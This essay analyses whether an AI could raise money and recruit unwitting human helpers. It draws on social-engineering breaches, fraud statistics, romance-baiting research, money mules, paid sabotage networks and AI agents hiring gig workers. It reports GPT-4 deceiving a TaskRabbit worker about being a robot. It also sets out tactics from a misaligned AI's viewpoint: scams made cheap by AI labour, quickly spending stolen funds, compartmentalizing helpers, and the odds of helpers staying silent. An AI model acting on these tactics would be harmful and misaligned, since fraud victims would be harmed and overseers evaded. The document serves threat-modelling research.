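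The hackers demanded $30 million, and Caesars bargained them down to about $15 million. 404 Media's *How the FBI Tracked, and Froze, Millions Sent to Criminals* reports, based on a court document, that the FBI froze much of this money when the hackers apparently tried to convert it into other cryptocurrencies. Caesars said it had taken steps to get the hackers to delete the stolen data but couldn't guarantee that they had.

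MGM refused to pay, 404 Media reports, and more than a week of disruption followed. The attack cost MGM about $110 million, compared with $15 million for Caesars, which paid. Caesars' lower cost may not be because it paid, since the two attacks may have differed in other ways and nothing in Caesars' filing shows that the payment kept its casinos open. A ransom can also fund the next attack, which an AI trying to reinvest its gains would want.

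### Clorox, Marks and Spencer and Coinbase

Clorox, an American maker of bleach and other household products, sued the IT contractor Cognizant for $380 million in July 2025. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 an intruder phoned its help desk, which Cognizant ran, and got new passwords without having to prove his identity. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services and that it had performed them reasonably. It said Clorox was responsible for its own security. Both sides accept that the attack did great damage. Clorox's staff processed orders by hand for weeks, and its sales fell by 20 percent that quarter.

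Clorox's account implies that one contractor's failure to follow a procedure cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while Cognizant's implies that the deeper fault was a network in which a reset password could lead to so much damage. These explanations are compatible. An intruder probably needs both a person who complies and a system that gives one login too much access to do damage on this scale.

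The British retailer Marks and Spencer was disrupted for even longer, taking no orders through its website for 46 days. Its shops stayed open, although some had empty shelves. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that intruders had got in on April 17, 2025 by impersonating someone, and that a third party was involved. The company noticed two days later. It expected the attack to cost about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and other savings.

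Criminals bribed Coinbase support contractors outside the United States to copy customers' records, including names, addresses and images of identity documents. The thefts began in December 2024 and affected 69,461 people, less than 1 percent of the exchange's monthly users. The contractors couldn't access customers' passwords or move their money, so the criminals planned to phone customers, pose as Coinbase and persuade them to send the money themselves.

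This was a small version of the reinvestment that an AI would need, and it partly failed. Coinbase's security monitoring had caught some of the contractors months before the criminals demanded $20 million in May 2025 to keep quiet, and the company had fired them. Coinbase refused the demand and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest. It still expected to spend between $180 million and $400 million on repairs and reimbursements to customers whom the callers had deceived.

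### One call to Odido

The most important theft of 2026 that began with support staff was at the Dutch telephone company Odido. *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that a hacker phoned a customer support agent, captured the agent's login details with a phishing page, and stole the personal information of more than six million people, about a third of the population of the Netherlands. The largest theft that year that began with any deceived employee was at Binance, where the employee was an engineer.

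In September 2026, Dutch police published a reconstruction of the call that used the hacker's real voice and asked the public to help identify him. Whittaker says the best voice-phishing hackers don't use AI, though it may make such attacks easier for beginners. He says hackers have breached other companies in similar ways, including Google, Cisco, the internet provider Charter and the phone company RingCentral.

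The Twitter attack had made this method famous six years earlier, yet it still worked on companies with large security teams. That is a reason to doubt that society would adapt quickly to a new trick. Part of the explanation may be that Odido's agent, like most support workers, still had to help strangers all day. An AI that could hold a convincing phone conversation might also make thousands of these calls at once, which no human gang can do, although a flood of odd calls would be easier to notice than one.

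Sometimes a worker's compliance gives intruders much less. In August 2026, an employee of the security company ReliaQuest gave a password to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that extorts companies over stolen data. The company confirmed this but disputed the group's claim of deeper access (Markovic, 2026, *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack*). If the company is right, the hackers gained little from the password beyond embarrassing ReliaQuest. Cases like this rarely become well known, so a list of famous break-ins exaggerates how much one person's compliance usually yields.

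### The cases compared

| Case | Who complied | Access gained | Loss | Time to detection | Time to recovery | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | Four employees, deceived | Account support tools; tweets from 45 accounts | About $118,000, taken from the public | About a day after the first calls | Most locked accounts back within two more days | Leader arrested after 16 days |
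| Clorox, 2023 | Contractor's help desk, deceived (alleged) | Company network | $380 million claimed in court | Within three days | About six weeks for normal ordering | None known |
| Caesars, 2023 | Outside IT support firm, deceived | Network and loyalty database | About $15 million ransom, much of it frozen | One day | No interruption, but the data is gone | A teenager surrendered in 2025 |
| MGM, 2023 | IT help desk, deceived (reported) | Network and customer data | About $110 million before insurance | Unclear | Over a week of disruption; nearly all guest systems back within a month | The same teenager |
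| Coinbase, 2024–25 | Support contractors, bribed | Records of 69,461 customers | $180–400 million expected | Over four months for the full theft | No interruption, but the data is gone | A former support agent, in India |
| Marks and Spencer, 2025 | A third party, deceived (reported) | Network and customer data | About £300 million before insurance | Two days | 46 days for website orders | Four people after about three months |
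| Odido, 2026 | One support agent, deceived | Records of over six million people | Unclear | Unclear | The data is gone | Police still seeking the caller in September 2026 |

The loss figures measure different things, so the column is only a rough guide. Twitter's figure covers what the public lost but not what the company spent on repairs. Most of the others are what the attack cost the victim, which is far more than the attackers gained. MGM's $110 million loss, for example, would have helped an AI that wanted to hurt the company but provided no money to one seeking funds.

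In most of these cases, the intruders still had work to do after someone complied. The Twitter hackers had to explore the company's systems and make a second round of calls, and intruders who lock a casino's computers need considerable skill once they get in. Coinbase is the exception, because the contractors already had access to the records. A bribed insider can therefore replace much of the technical work, but only as far as that person's permissions allow.

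Arrests often came too late to prevent further attacks. Investigators blame the casino attacks on Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young hackers. The Record reports that the teenager suspected of taking part surrendered in September 2025, two years after the attacks. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) reports that American prosecutors accuse members of the group of 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, and say that victims paid at least $115 million. If the charges are right, the group kept breaking in for more than three years even though its methods were publicly known.

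The group eventually lost members to prison. Thalha Jubair and Owen Flowers received prison sentences after admitting they attacked London's transport authority in 2024 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks*). Krebs on Security had earlier reported that police arrested both men over the attack on Marks and Spencer. In November 2026, a court sentenced Tyler Buchanan, another hacker with ties to the group, to six years for a phishing campaign that took more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency from individuals (Martin, 2026, *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*). Although an AI can't go to prison, fear of prison might make its human helpers harder to recruit.

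### Would they have done more if they had wanted to?

The Twitter hackers could tweet as Joe Biden a few months before he was elected president, and they used his account to ask for bitcoin. This could mean that a few hours' access to famous accounts isn't worth much, or that these hackers wanted money and rare usernames and didn't think of anything bigger.

An earlier attack suggests the 2020 hackers could have done far more damage. In April 2013, hackers who supported the Syrian government took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and falsely announced explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion in value within minutes, then recovered almost as fast once people learned the story was false. The 2020 hackers controlled dozens of famous accounts and could have posted many such stories at once, during a pandemic and an election campaign,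 but they seem to have had little wish to cause that kind of disruption.

The intruders could not easily keep control, because they relied on a support worker's access, which the company could revoke as soon as it understood what had happened. Even if the Twitter hackers had been more ambitious, Twitter still owned the servers and could delete any tweet or lock any account, and Biden could have gone on television to deny whatever they had written in his name. Staff at the casinos could likewise turn the machines off and rebuild them.

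Twitter noticed the intrusion quickly because the hackers tweeted to millions of people. The theft at Coinbase went on for months because the bribed contractors were only looking at records, which was part of their job. A patient intruder at Twitter could have posted nothing, read private messages for as long as possible, and perhaps found something to use for blackmail. So an AI that was willing to do little with its access might keep it longer than these intruders did. But each time it tried to use what it had read, someone would have a reason to ask how it knew.

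None of these intruders tried to take over an institution, so the lack of a takeover is weak evidence that it can't be done. How the companies recovered is stronger evidence. MGM still had the buildings, the staff and the legal right to switch everything off, so it didn't need to outwit or persuade its attackers.

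## How much money fraud takes from a small share of people

Someone who has wired their savings to a thief can't recover as MGM did, and usually has to hope a bank stops the payment in time. Fraud may therefore be the easiest way for an AI without a body to raise money, and it doesn't require finding anyone with special access.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million internet crime complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26 percent more than the year before. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, received 3 million fraud reports with losses of $15.9 billion, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The two totals overlap because the FBI's complaints also go into the FTC's database. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that scams took between $18 billion and $37 billion in East and Southeast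 Asia in 2023, much of it for criminal groups that run guarded scam compounds there.

### Most of the money comes from a few victims

About 15 million Americans fell victim to scams in 2025, and scammers tried to reach nearly 75 percent of the population, according to FindKnowDo's *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis*. If both figures are right, about one in 17 of the people scammers targeted became a victim.

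Americans aged 60 and over who reported a fraud loss to the FTC in 2025 lost a median of about $900, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026). But losses above $100,000 made up 6 percent of their loss reports and 70 percent of the money, an average of more than $300,000 each. There were 6,769 of these reports, up from 1,136 in 2020. The United States has about 80 million people over 60, so only about one in 12,000 reported losing that much. The true share is higher, partly because fewer than half of all fraud reports give the victim's age, according to Rijo's *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (2026).

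The FBI's figures show which kinds of fraud produce the large losses. The averages in the table come from dividing losses by complaints.

| Kind of fraud | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise (impostors redirect a company's payments) | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | $123,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $44,700 |
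| Romance and false friendship | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |

Investment fraud made up 7 percent of complaints and 41 percent of losses. Most of it involved cryptocurrency, with an average loss of about $117,000. At that average, an AI would need about 850 victims, or one American in 400,000, to take $100 million, which would rent a great many servers. However, people who complain to the FBI have probably lost more than most victims, and criminals have to spend part of what they take on moving it.

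Business email compromise can concentrate losses even further, because the person deceived is spending an employer's money. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like several colleagues and authorized transfers of about $25 million. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) says the criminals built the call from pre-recorded fake video.

### The losses nobody reports

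Research cited by the FTC found that only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. People who lose a house are probably more likely to complain than people who lose $40, so multiplying reported losses by 21 to account for unreported fraud would probably overstate the total.

The FTC estimates that fraud cost people over 60 between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025, depending on the method. The agency says that under-reporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood" (quoted in Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*). For all ages, it estimated that the cost in 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion. According to FindKnowDo, the House committee's report treats almost the same figure as the likely total, although the FTC gave it as an upper estimate.

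The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates 2025 losses at $148.2 billion, about seven times the FBI's total. The federation's estimates for cryptocurrency and AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to assume that victims report every kind of fraud equally often. In March 2026, the US Government Accountability Office was still asking agencies to produce one government-wide estimate of how many people scams affect (Bagdoyan, *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*, 2026). The reported losses are a safe minimum, and they are already large enough to support the argument about AI.

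### Romance baiting and the people who do the typing

Many of the largest losses come from romance baiting. A scammer starts a friendship or romance with someone online and builds trust over weeks or months before mentioning an investment that has done well. The victim puts in some money, sees false profits on a fake trading site, and puts in more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammer demands fees and eventually disappears.

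Fraud cases partly answer the objection that agreeing to a small request doesn't show someone would agree to a grave one. The FBI describes stopping one victim who was about to sell her house to invest $500,000 and another who was about to cash out $750,000 of retirement savings. But the victims thought they were making themselves richer, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would knowingly commit a crime. It does show that people can keep complying for months if they still believe the false story.

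Keeping up the story takes a lot of work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in the scam business and five victims. Most of the workers were survivors of trafficking whom gangs had forced to scam others. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent made first contact and built trust. The other 13 percent were managers and specialists, who took over when it was time to take the money.

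Most conversations bring in no money, and a worker can't tell at the start which ones will pay. The gangs therefore have workers find out early how much money someone has and how trusting they are. Workers drop anyone who is poor, rarely answers or keeps expressing doubts. Even so, a worker may have dozens of conversations going at once, under quotas that managers enforce with threats and violence.

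The gangs found workers largely by kidnapping and deceiving people. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that gangs might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. The House committee put the total for those two countries and Laos as high as 300,000.

### Why a scammer might prefer a bad story

In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why so many email scammers claimed to be Nigerian officials with a fortune to share. Nearly everyone recognized that story as a scam, and a more believable one should get more replies.

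Herley answered that most of those replies would be worthless. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but a person has to answer everyone who writes back, and most of them will become suspicious before they pay. An absurd story drives the sceptics away before the scammer has spent any time on them. The few who still reply are much more likely to send money.

Suppose a scammer emails a million people, and 100 of them would eventually send $2,000 each if someone kept up a conversation with them. These numbers are invented, as are the ones that follow. An absurd story gets replies from 30 of those 100 and from 100 other people. A believable story gets replies from 60 of the 100 and from 10,000 other people. The table compares the two stories when each conversation costs $20 in human labour and when an AI holds it for 20 cents.

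| | Absurd story | Believable story |
|---|---|---|
| People who pay | 30 | 60 |
| People who reply but never pay | 100 | 10,000 |
| Money taken | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Profit at $20 a conversation | $57,400 | A loss of $81,200 |
| Profit at 20 cents a conversation | $59,974 | $117,988 |

The believable story brings in twice as much money but is still the worse choice when humans do the work. If cheap AI labour replaces them, it becomes the better choice and the number of victims doubles.

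Density, the share of people who would eventually pay, matters as much as the story. Let *d* be the density, *t* the share of those people who reply, *f* the share of everyone else who replies, *G* the gain from each victim and *k* the cost of a conversation. When *d* is small and *k* is much less than *G*, a scam breaks even at about

*d* = *fk*/(*tG*)

For the believable story, *f* is 1 percent and *t* is 60 percent. The scammer needs about 170 potential victims per million people to break even if each conversation costs $20, but fewer than two if it costs 20 cents.

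Herley also showed that when labour is expensive, the number of victims falls faster than the share of people who would pay. If that share were one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the believable story would be more profitable even with human labour, and the scammer would find 600 victims per million people. At one in 10,000, the scammer has to switch to the absurd story and finds only 30. The share falls tenfold but the number of victims falls twentyfold, because the scammer can no longer afford to look for most of them. People who would have fallen for a better story have been safe partly because they were too expensive to find.

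Cheap AI labour removes much of that protection. It also weakens a popular form of revenge, in which volunteers waste scammers' time by pretending to be victims. A gang takes a real loss when one of its workers spends ten hours talking to a volunteer, but an AI can do the same work for pennies.

But scammers need online profiles, bank accounts and ways to launder money as well as labour, and an AI that holds more conversations will use up more of them. An absurd story also drives away people who might report the scam, and cheap labour doesn't remove that advantage. If 2 percent of those who reply without paying later report the scam, the believable story in the example produces 200 reports and the absurd one produces two. An AI might still prefer the absurd story if it lost a bank account with each report.

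### A week with an AI friend

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build trust as scammers do. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat by text with two people for a week in a study of how people form relationships online. One was actually an AI. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' methods but kept the conversations platonic.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of them, and the human partners persuaded 18 percent. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more. They sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive". Some briefly suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which.

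The study had only 22 volunteers, so the 46 percent who agreed to the AI's request were ten people, and the 18 percent who agreed to the human's were four. Everyone received both requests, so the appropriate test is the exact version of McNemar's, which compares each person's two answers. On that test, the gap would be statistically significant only if all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. The difference in trust is stronger evidence, because it would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time if the partners were equally trusted. Ashraf cites the compliance rates as direct evidence that AI "already outperforms human operators", but a difference of six installations is too small to support that conclusion.

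The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while a worker in a scam compound may have months of practice and a violent boss. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than investing a pension.

The researchers asked the volunteers to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. This removed the hardest part of a real scam, getting a stranger to keep replying. Ten of the 32 people who started the study still dropped out, for reasons they said were unrelated to it.

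On the other hand, the AI ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and much stronger models now exist. Part of its advantage came from being attentive and always available to talk, which would help it equally in a real fraud. The experiment makes it plausible that an AI could do most of the work that 87 percent of the staff did in that division in Myanmar, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many people would then hand over their savings.

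### AI in real frauds

Scam compounds already use AI heavily, but mainly to help their workers. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about it from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for instance to translate messages or draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Some said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for an AI model, so the 20-cent conversation in the example above may not yet have been available to them. That may change soon, because the price of using models has been falling. The gangs also have another reason to switch to AI, since police would find it harder to shut down a program than to raid a building full of captive workers.

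Insiders consistently said that gangs left the final stage to their most skilled people, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. If software did everything else, a gang of 300 might need only 40 people for the final stage, and a capable enough AI might not need them either.

The FBI began counting complaints that mentioned AI with its 2025 figures, which recorded 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses. Victims reported losing only a little over $5 million to scams that used a cloned voice to imitate a relative in distress, though these scams get a lot of attention.

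About 4 percent of reported losses involved AI. This figure is almost certainly too low, because people who notice the AI are less likely to be defrauded, and the FBI thinks many victims don't realize how much AI was involved. But the figure also includes cases in which AI played only a minor part, such as improving a criminal's English.

The timing of the losses suggests that AI didn't cause most of the growth in fraud. Losses reported to the FTC roughly tripled between 2020 and 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that period. Reported losses rose by less than 80 percent over the next three years.

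Figures for cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 offer weak support for Herley's model. Complaints rose by 48 percent and losses by 25 percent, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16 percent. The average would fall if labour had become cheaper, because gangs could then afford to pursue people with less money. It could also have fallen because the FBI encouraged more people to complain or caught some frauds earlier.

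### Getting the money back

Fraud yields less if the authorities can take the money back. The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers before criminals can move the money on. In 2025 it tried this in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 percent.

A single fraud report can protect other people. In March 2025, a property buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to an account chosen by a criminal. The account's owner was himself the victim of another scam. After the fraud was reported, the team had the account frozen. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The bank that held the account recognized it and warned the city's bank, which recalled the payment. An AI that needs bank accounts would have the same problem each time a victim reported one.

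But $679 million is only about 3 percent of the losses reported to the FBI that year. The process works best when the victim paid by bank transfer and notices the fraud within a day or two. Romance-baiting victims pay in cryptocurrency and often take months to notice. People over 60 reported losing $7.7 billion in all, and the team froze $33 million for them.

The FBI also looks for victims who are still paying. In 2025 it warned 3,780 people that their cryptocurrency investment was a fraud, and 78 percent of them did not know. It estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. Warnings can help, but a sceptic can't count on victims to report someone they still think is a friend.

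Software also has trouble recognizing romance baiting. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three companies' content filters. None of the filters correctly identified any of them, although one caught nearly all of a set of fake tax demands. Romance baiting looks like two people being kind to each other until someone mentions money. A filter that judged whole conversations instead of single messages might do better, and a bank can still question the payment at the end.

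Courts can recover money from businesses within their reach. The FTC obtained more than $1.8 billion for consumers in its 2025 financial year from companies it could sue, but it concedes that the risk of a civil case won't always deter foreign criminals.

Authorities have had one major success against a foreign group. In October 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had taken control of 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, and asked a court to let the government keep them. They accused Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, of running compounds where captive workers carried out romance-baiting scams. The company denied wrongdoing. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China.

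That is 22 times what the FBI's team froze in all of 2025, and it shows that even a rich group with powerful friends can lose its savings. But prosecutors say the scheme began around 2015, so the group would have had about ten years to spend and reinvest what it took.

The $15 billion also overstates what the group lost. Arkham, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had earlier linked almost exactly this number of bitcoin to a theft in December 2020 from LuBian, a mining business that prosecutors connect to Chen. The coins were worth about $3.5 billion then, so most of their later value came from bitcoin's rising price. If Arkham is right, the group lost the coins almost five years before the indictment, and prosecutors say the compounds kept operating. They still had captive workers, local protection and a supply of new victims.

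An AI could learn from this not to keep its money in one place for years. If it spent stolen funds on computing within days, its accounts would hold little to freeze. But it would then depend on the companies renting it the computers, and an investigator who followed the payments could ask them to switch the machines off.

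## Whether people can serve a plan they do not understand

Money launderers need account holders, who can move stolen money without knowing where it came from. Accomplices can also lend a real address, as Americans who host laptops for North Korean workers do. Compartmentalization, or keeping helpers ignorant of the plan, would let an AI use people who would refuse if they knew its aim. This also weakens the objection that few people agree to grave requests, because each helper receives only a small one.

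Compartmentalization has two disadvantages. First, helpers who don't know the aim can't correct errors. Suppose someone pays a courier to leave a parcel at a hotel desk on Tuesday, but the guest it is meant for arrives a day late. An accomplice who knew about the guest would wait until Wednesday, but the courier still leaves the parcel on Tuesday. Second, the plan needs a coordinator to keep all of it in mind, check that each piece got done and send new instructions when one didn't.

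Two arson attempts in Lithuania in September 2024 had both problems. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), published by the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research institute in The Hague, attributes them to a network run by Russian military intelligence. Two men made the first attempt, on a company that makes equipment for Ukraine's army. Two others travelled from Spain for the second and failed to set the equipment alight. The network also used a go-between in Spain and sent a sixth man to look at the damage.

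An AI might be unusually good at coordination, since it could message hundreds of helpers at once and remember what it had told each of them. But it couldn't see the place where a helper was working, so it would have to pay a second person to check on the first, and either of them could call the police.

### Money mules

Police know a lot about money mules because banks keep records of every transfer. The European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* describes a 2023 operation by 26 countries and Europol, the European Union's police agency. They identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules per recruiter, and arrested 1,013 people.

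It is much less clear how many of the mules understood what they were doing. The FBI distinguishes three kinds in IC3's *Money Mules*. Unwitting mules believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner, witting mules ignore warning signs, and complicit mules know that the money is criminal. Witting mules generally start out unwitting, so the same person may belong to different groups at different times.

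The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules* describes a campaign in which American agencies acted against more than 3,000 mules. They sent about 2,970 warning letters and charged just over 20 people with knowingly taking part. Fewer than one in 100 faced charges, but that doesn't mean the rest were innocent. Sending a letter takes much less work than prosecuting someone, which requires proving what they knew.

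The British government commissioned one of the few studies to ask money mules directly, *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 208 people who had said they would be willing to move money in hypothetical situations, 99 of whom had done it. In 80 percent of cases the request came from someone they knew, online or in person. About a third of the cases involved a single occasion, and most people's involvement lasted less than a month. The sample wasn't representative, and all nine mules who gave long interviews were unwitting, so this study can't show what share of mules understood what they were doing either.

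Unwitting helpers who discover the truth don't always report it. Some money mules stopped when a friend or relative confirmed their suspicions, and others when the bank closed their account. But professionals who work with mules told researchers that people hesitate to come forward because they fear losing their accounts and don't know whether the police will treat them as victims or criminals. Recruiters also moved from persuasion to threats when a mule hesitated.

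The importance of personal trust would hinder an AI that approached strangers, though less so if the "someone they knew" could be an online friend. A job offer can also take the place of a friendship. On October 14, 2026, Latvian police detained a courier born in 1959 who they say collected cash from fraud victims and carried some of it abroad. According to Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026), he said that a foreign company had offered him a job and that he had never met his employer. He had a motive to say so, but if his account is true, he would have noticed no difference had the employer been software.

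### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

People may also have unknowingly carried out more serious crimes than moving money. The best-known case is the killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport on February 13, 2017. Two women, Siti Aisyah of Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong of Vietnam, smeared a nerve agent on his face, and he died within two hours.

Both women said they thought they were taking part in a television prank. Reuters' *Murder at the airport* notes that Huong wore a shirt with "LOL" on it. *North Korea*, a news report from soon after the killing, says that Indonesia's police chief, citing the Malaysian police, said the women had already played three or four such pranks with water and been paid a few dollars each time. If so, the organisers had given them a harmless explanation and let them practise the prank until it seemed ordinary.

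The judge, Azmi Ariffin, was not persuaded. Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018) reports that he inferred a "well-planned conspiracy" between the women and four North Korean men. He relied partly on airport footage of the women hurrying to separate washrooms, which he took to mean that they knew they had poison on their hands. Their haste is suspicious, but someone might also hurry to wash off an unpleasant liquid without knowing it was poison. He ruled only that the prosecution had shown enough to require the women to present a defence, and had not yet reached a verdict.

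No court ever decided what Aisyah and Huong knew. In March 2019 prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah without giving a reason. DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* points out that this was not an acquittal. Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in April and left prison in May. Lowy Institute's *Making a murderer* attributes both outcomes largely to diplomacy. Malaysia's attorney general cited "the good relations" with Indonesia, and Vietnam's government had pleaded for Huong.

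If the women told the truth about believing it was a prank, people who don't know the real plan can be led to kill someone in public for very little money. But according to the prosecution, the four men who organised the killing recruited and trained the women in person and handed them a banned chemical weapon. An AI would have needed other people to do those things, and whoever supplied the poison could hardly have believed it was for a prank.

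### Saboteurs for hire

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its intelligence services have paid people across Europe to start fires, vandalize buildings and photograph infrastructure, often without meeting them. By February 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) had counted 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators. About 95 percent of the perpetrators had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and money was their main motive.

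Only 25 of the 172 were 21 or younger, 11 of them under 18, although news coverage often features teenagers. The German broadcaster DW reported that the average age in an earlier version of the dataset was 30. Forty-four of the 172 had criminal records. Many others were refugees or migrants with debts or no job.

The pay is low for the risk. Charter97 (2026), a Belarusian news site, cites analysts who found that offers ranged from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for serious crimes, and that several saboteurs received nothing. The Week's *The secret lives of Russian saboteurs* describes a man, desperate for money, whose recruiters first asked him only to take photographs, then promised him $4,000 to burn down a building in Wrocław, Poland. ICCT found that recruits often started with small, simple tasks and moved on to more serious, better-paid ones.

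This is some of the strongest evidence that small favours can lead to grave ones, but it is weaker evidence for compartmentalization. Many recruits didn't know they were working for Russia. But someone who sets fire to a warehouse still knows he is committing arson, even if he doesn't know who wanted the fire or why.

The more difficult attacks also tended to go to people who knew whom they were working for. ICCT identified 26 supporters of the Kremlin, all but one of whom knew they were acting for Russian intelligence. They often earned several thousand euros, while most of those who travelled to another country for a job got a few hundred. ICCT thinks the supporters earned more because they were willing to carry out more sophisticated attacks. A coordinator may therefore need a believer to plan something like an attack on a military base, even though it can apparently hire almost anyone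 for simple jobs such as spray painting a wall.

The attacks' failure rate is hard to estimate. In the earlier dataset, saboteurs carried out 89 attacks and the authorities foiled 21, a failure rate of 19 percent. The researchers warned that the true number of foiled plots was probably much higher, because intelligence services don't disclose them all. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded. If they are comparing against the same 89 successful attacks, they must have foiled at least 69 plots that the dataset missed. The services benefit from sounding effective, but they also have good reasons to keep their successes quiet.

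The arrest rate is even less certain, because a list of perpetrators leaves out anyone who was never identified. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and ICCT notes that they rarely identify the people responsible. Some of these incidents may have been accidents or ordinary vandalism.

### When the employer is software

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described an early test of whether an AI could use a hired worker. Evaluators had the model try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep software out. The model asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. People helped the model with much of the process, and the test is now mainly of historical interest.

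In 2026, AI agents can hire people without that help. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that Rentahuman.ai, which The Decoder thought was probably a joke, had more than 776,000 sign-ups by its own count. The tasks JURIST found were small, such as checking that a shop's address exists.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 tasks publicly visible on the site one day in February. Software had posted at least 99 of them, though a person may have been directing it. The median pay was $25. Workers saw a description of the task but not its purpose. They also couldn't tell who the employer was, because the site labelled the poster of all 99 software-posted tasks as "human".

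Some of the tasks were plainly dubious, such as opening accounts for someone else or standing in for another person. Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, with only one false alarm, but the site wasn't using any such rules. Demand for this kind of work is older than AI agents, though. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuses such as creating fake accounts.

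The 303 tasks had room for 12,049 people and attracted 50,953 applications, more than four for each place. These applications show that many people will apply for work from an unknown employer, but not that they would do the work. Of the 37 tasks marked as complete, 35 had no record of anyone filling them. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a task, sent proof and never got a reply or any money. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter also earned nothing.

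The company says it has since moved on to more substantial work, and the website of its investor, Y Combinator, carries its description of data collection for robotics companies and an AI-managed laundromat. Running a laundromat requires people to turn up every week and deal with broken machines, so it would be a better test of coordination than photographing a street sign.

Screening single tasks can't stop a plan whose pieces all look harmless. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that filters must therefore assess combinations of tasks. This is much harder than spotting a request to open a hundred accounts, especially if no single company sees all the pieces. The paper also warns that the results from Rentahuman.ai need to be replicated on other sites before anyone can say how common abuse is.

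### The arithmetic of silence

More helpers mean more chances for someone to talk. If each of *k* helpers stays silent with probability *q*, and they decide independently, then

chance that the plan stays hidden = *q*ᵏ

With a hundred helpers who are each 99 percent likely to stay silent, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent.

| Chance that each helper stays silent | 10 helpers | 100 helpers | 1,000 helpers |
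|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An AI with a hundred helpers would have a 90 percent chance of keeping them all quiet only if no more than about one person in 950 would talk. A plan with ten helpers is much easier to hide, which favours versions of the argument in which the AI needs only a few people.

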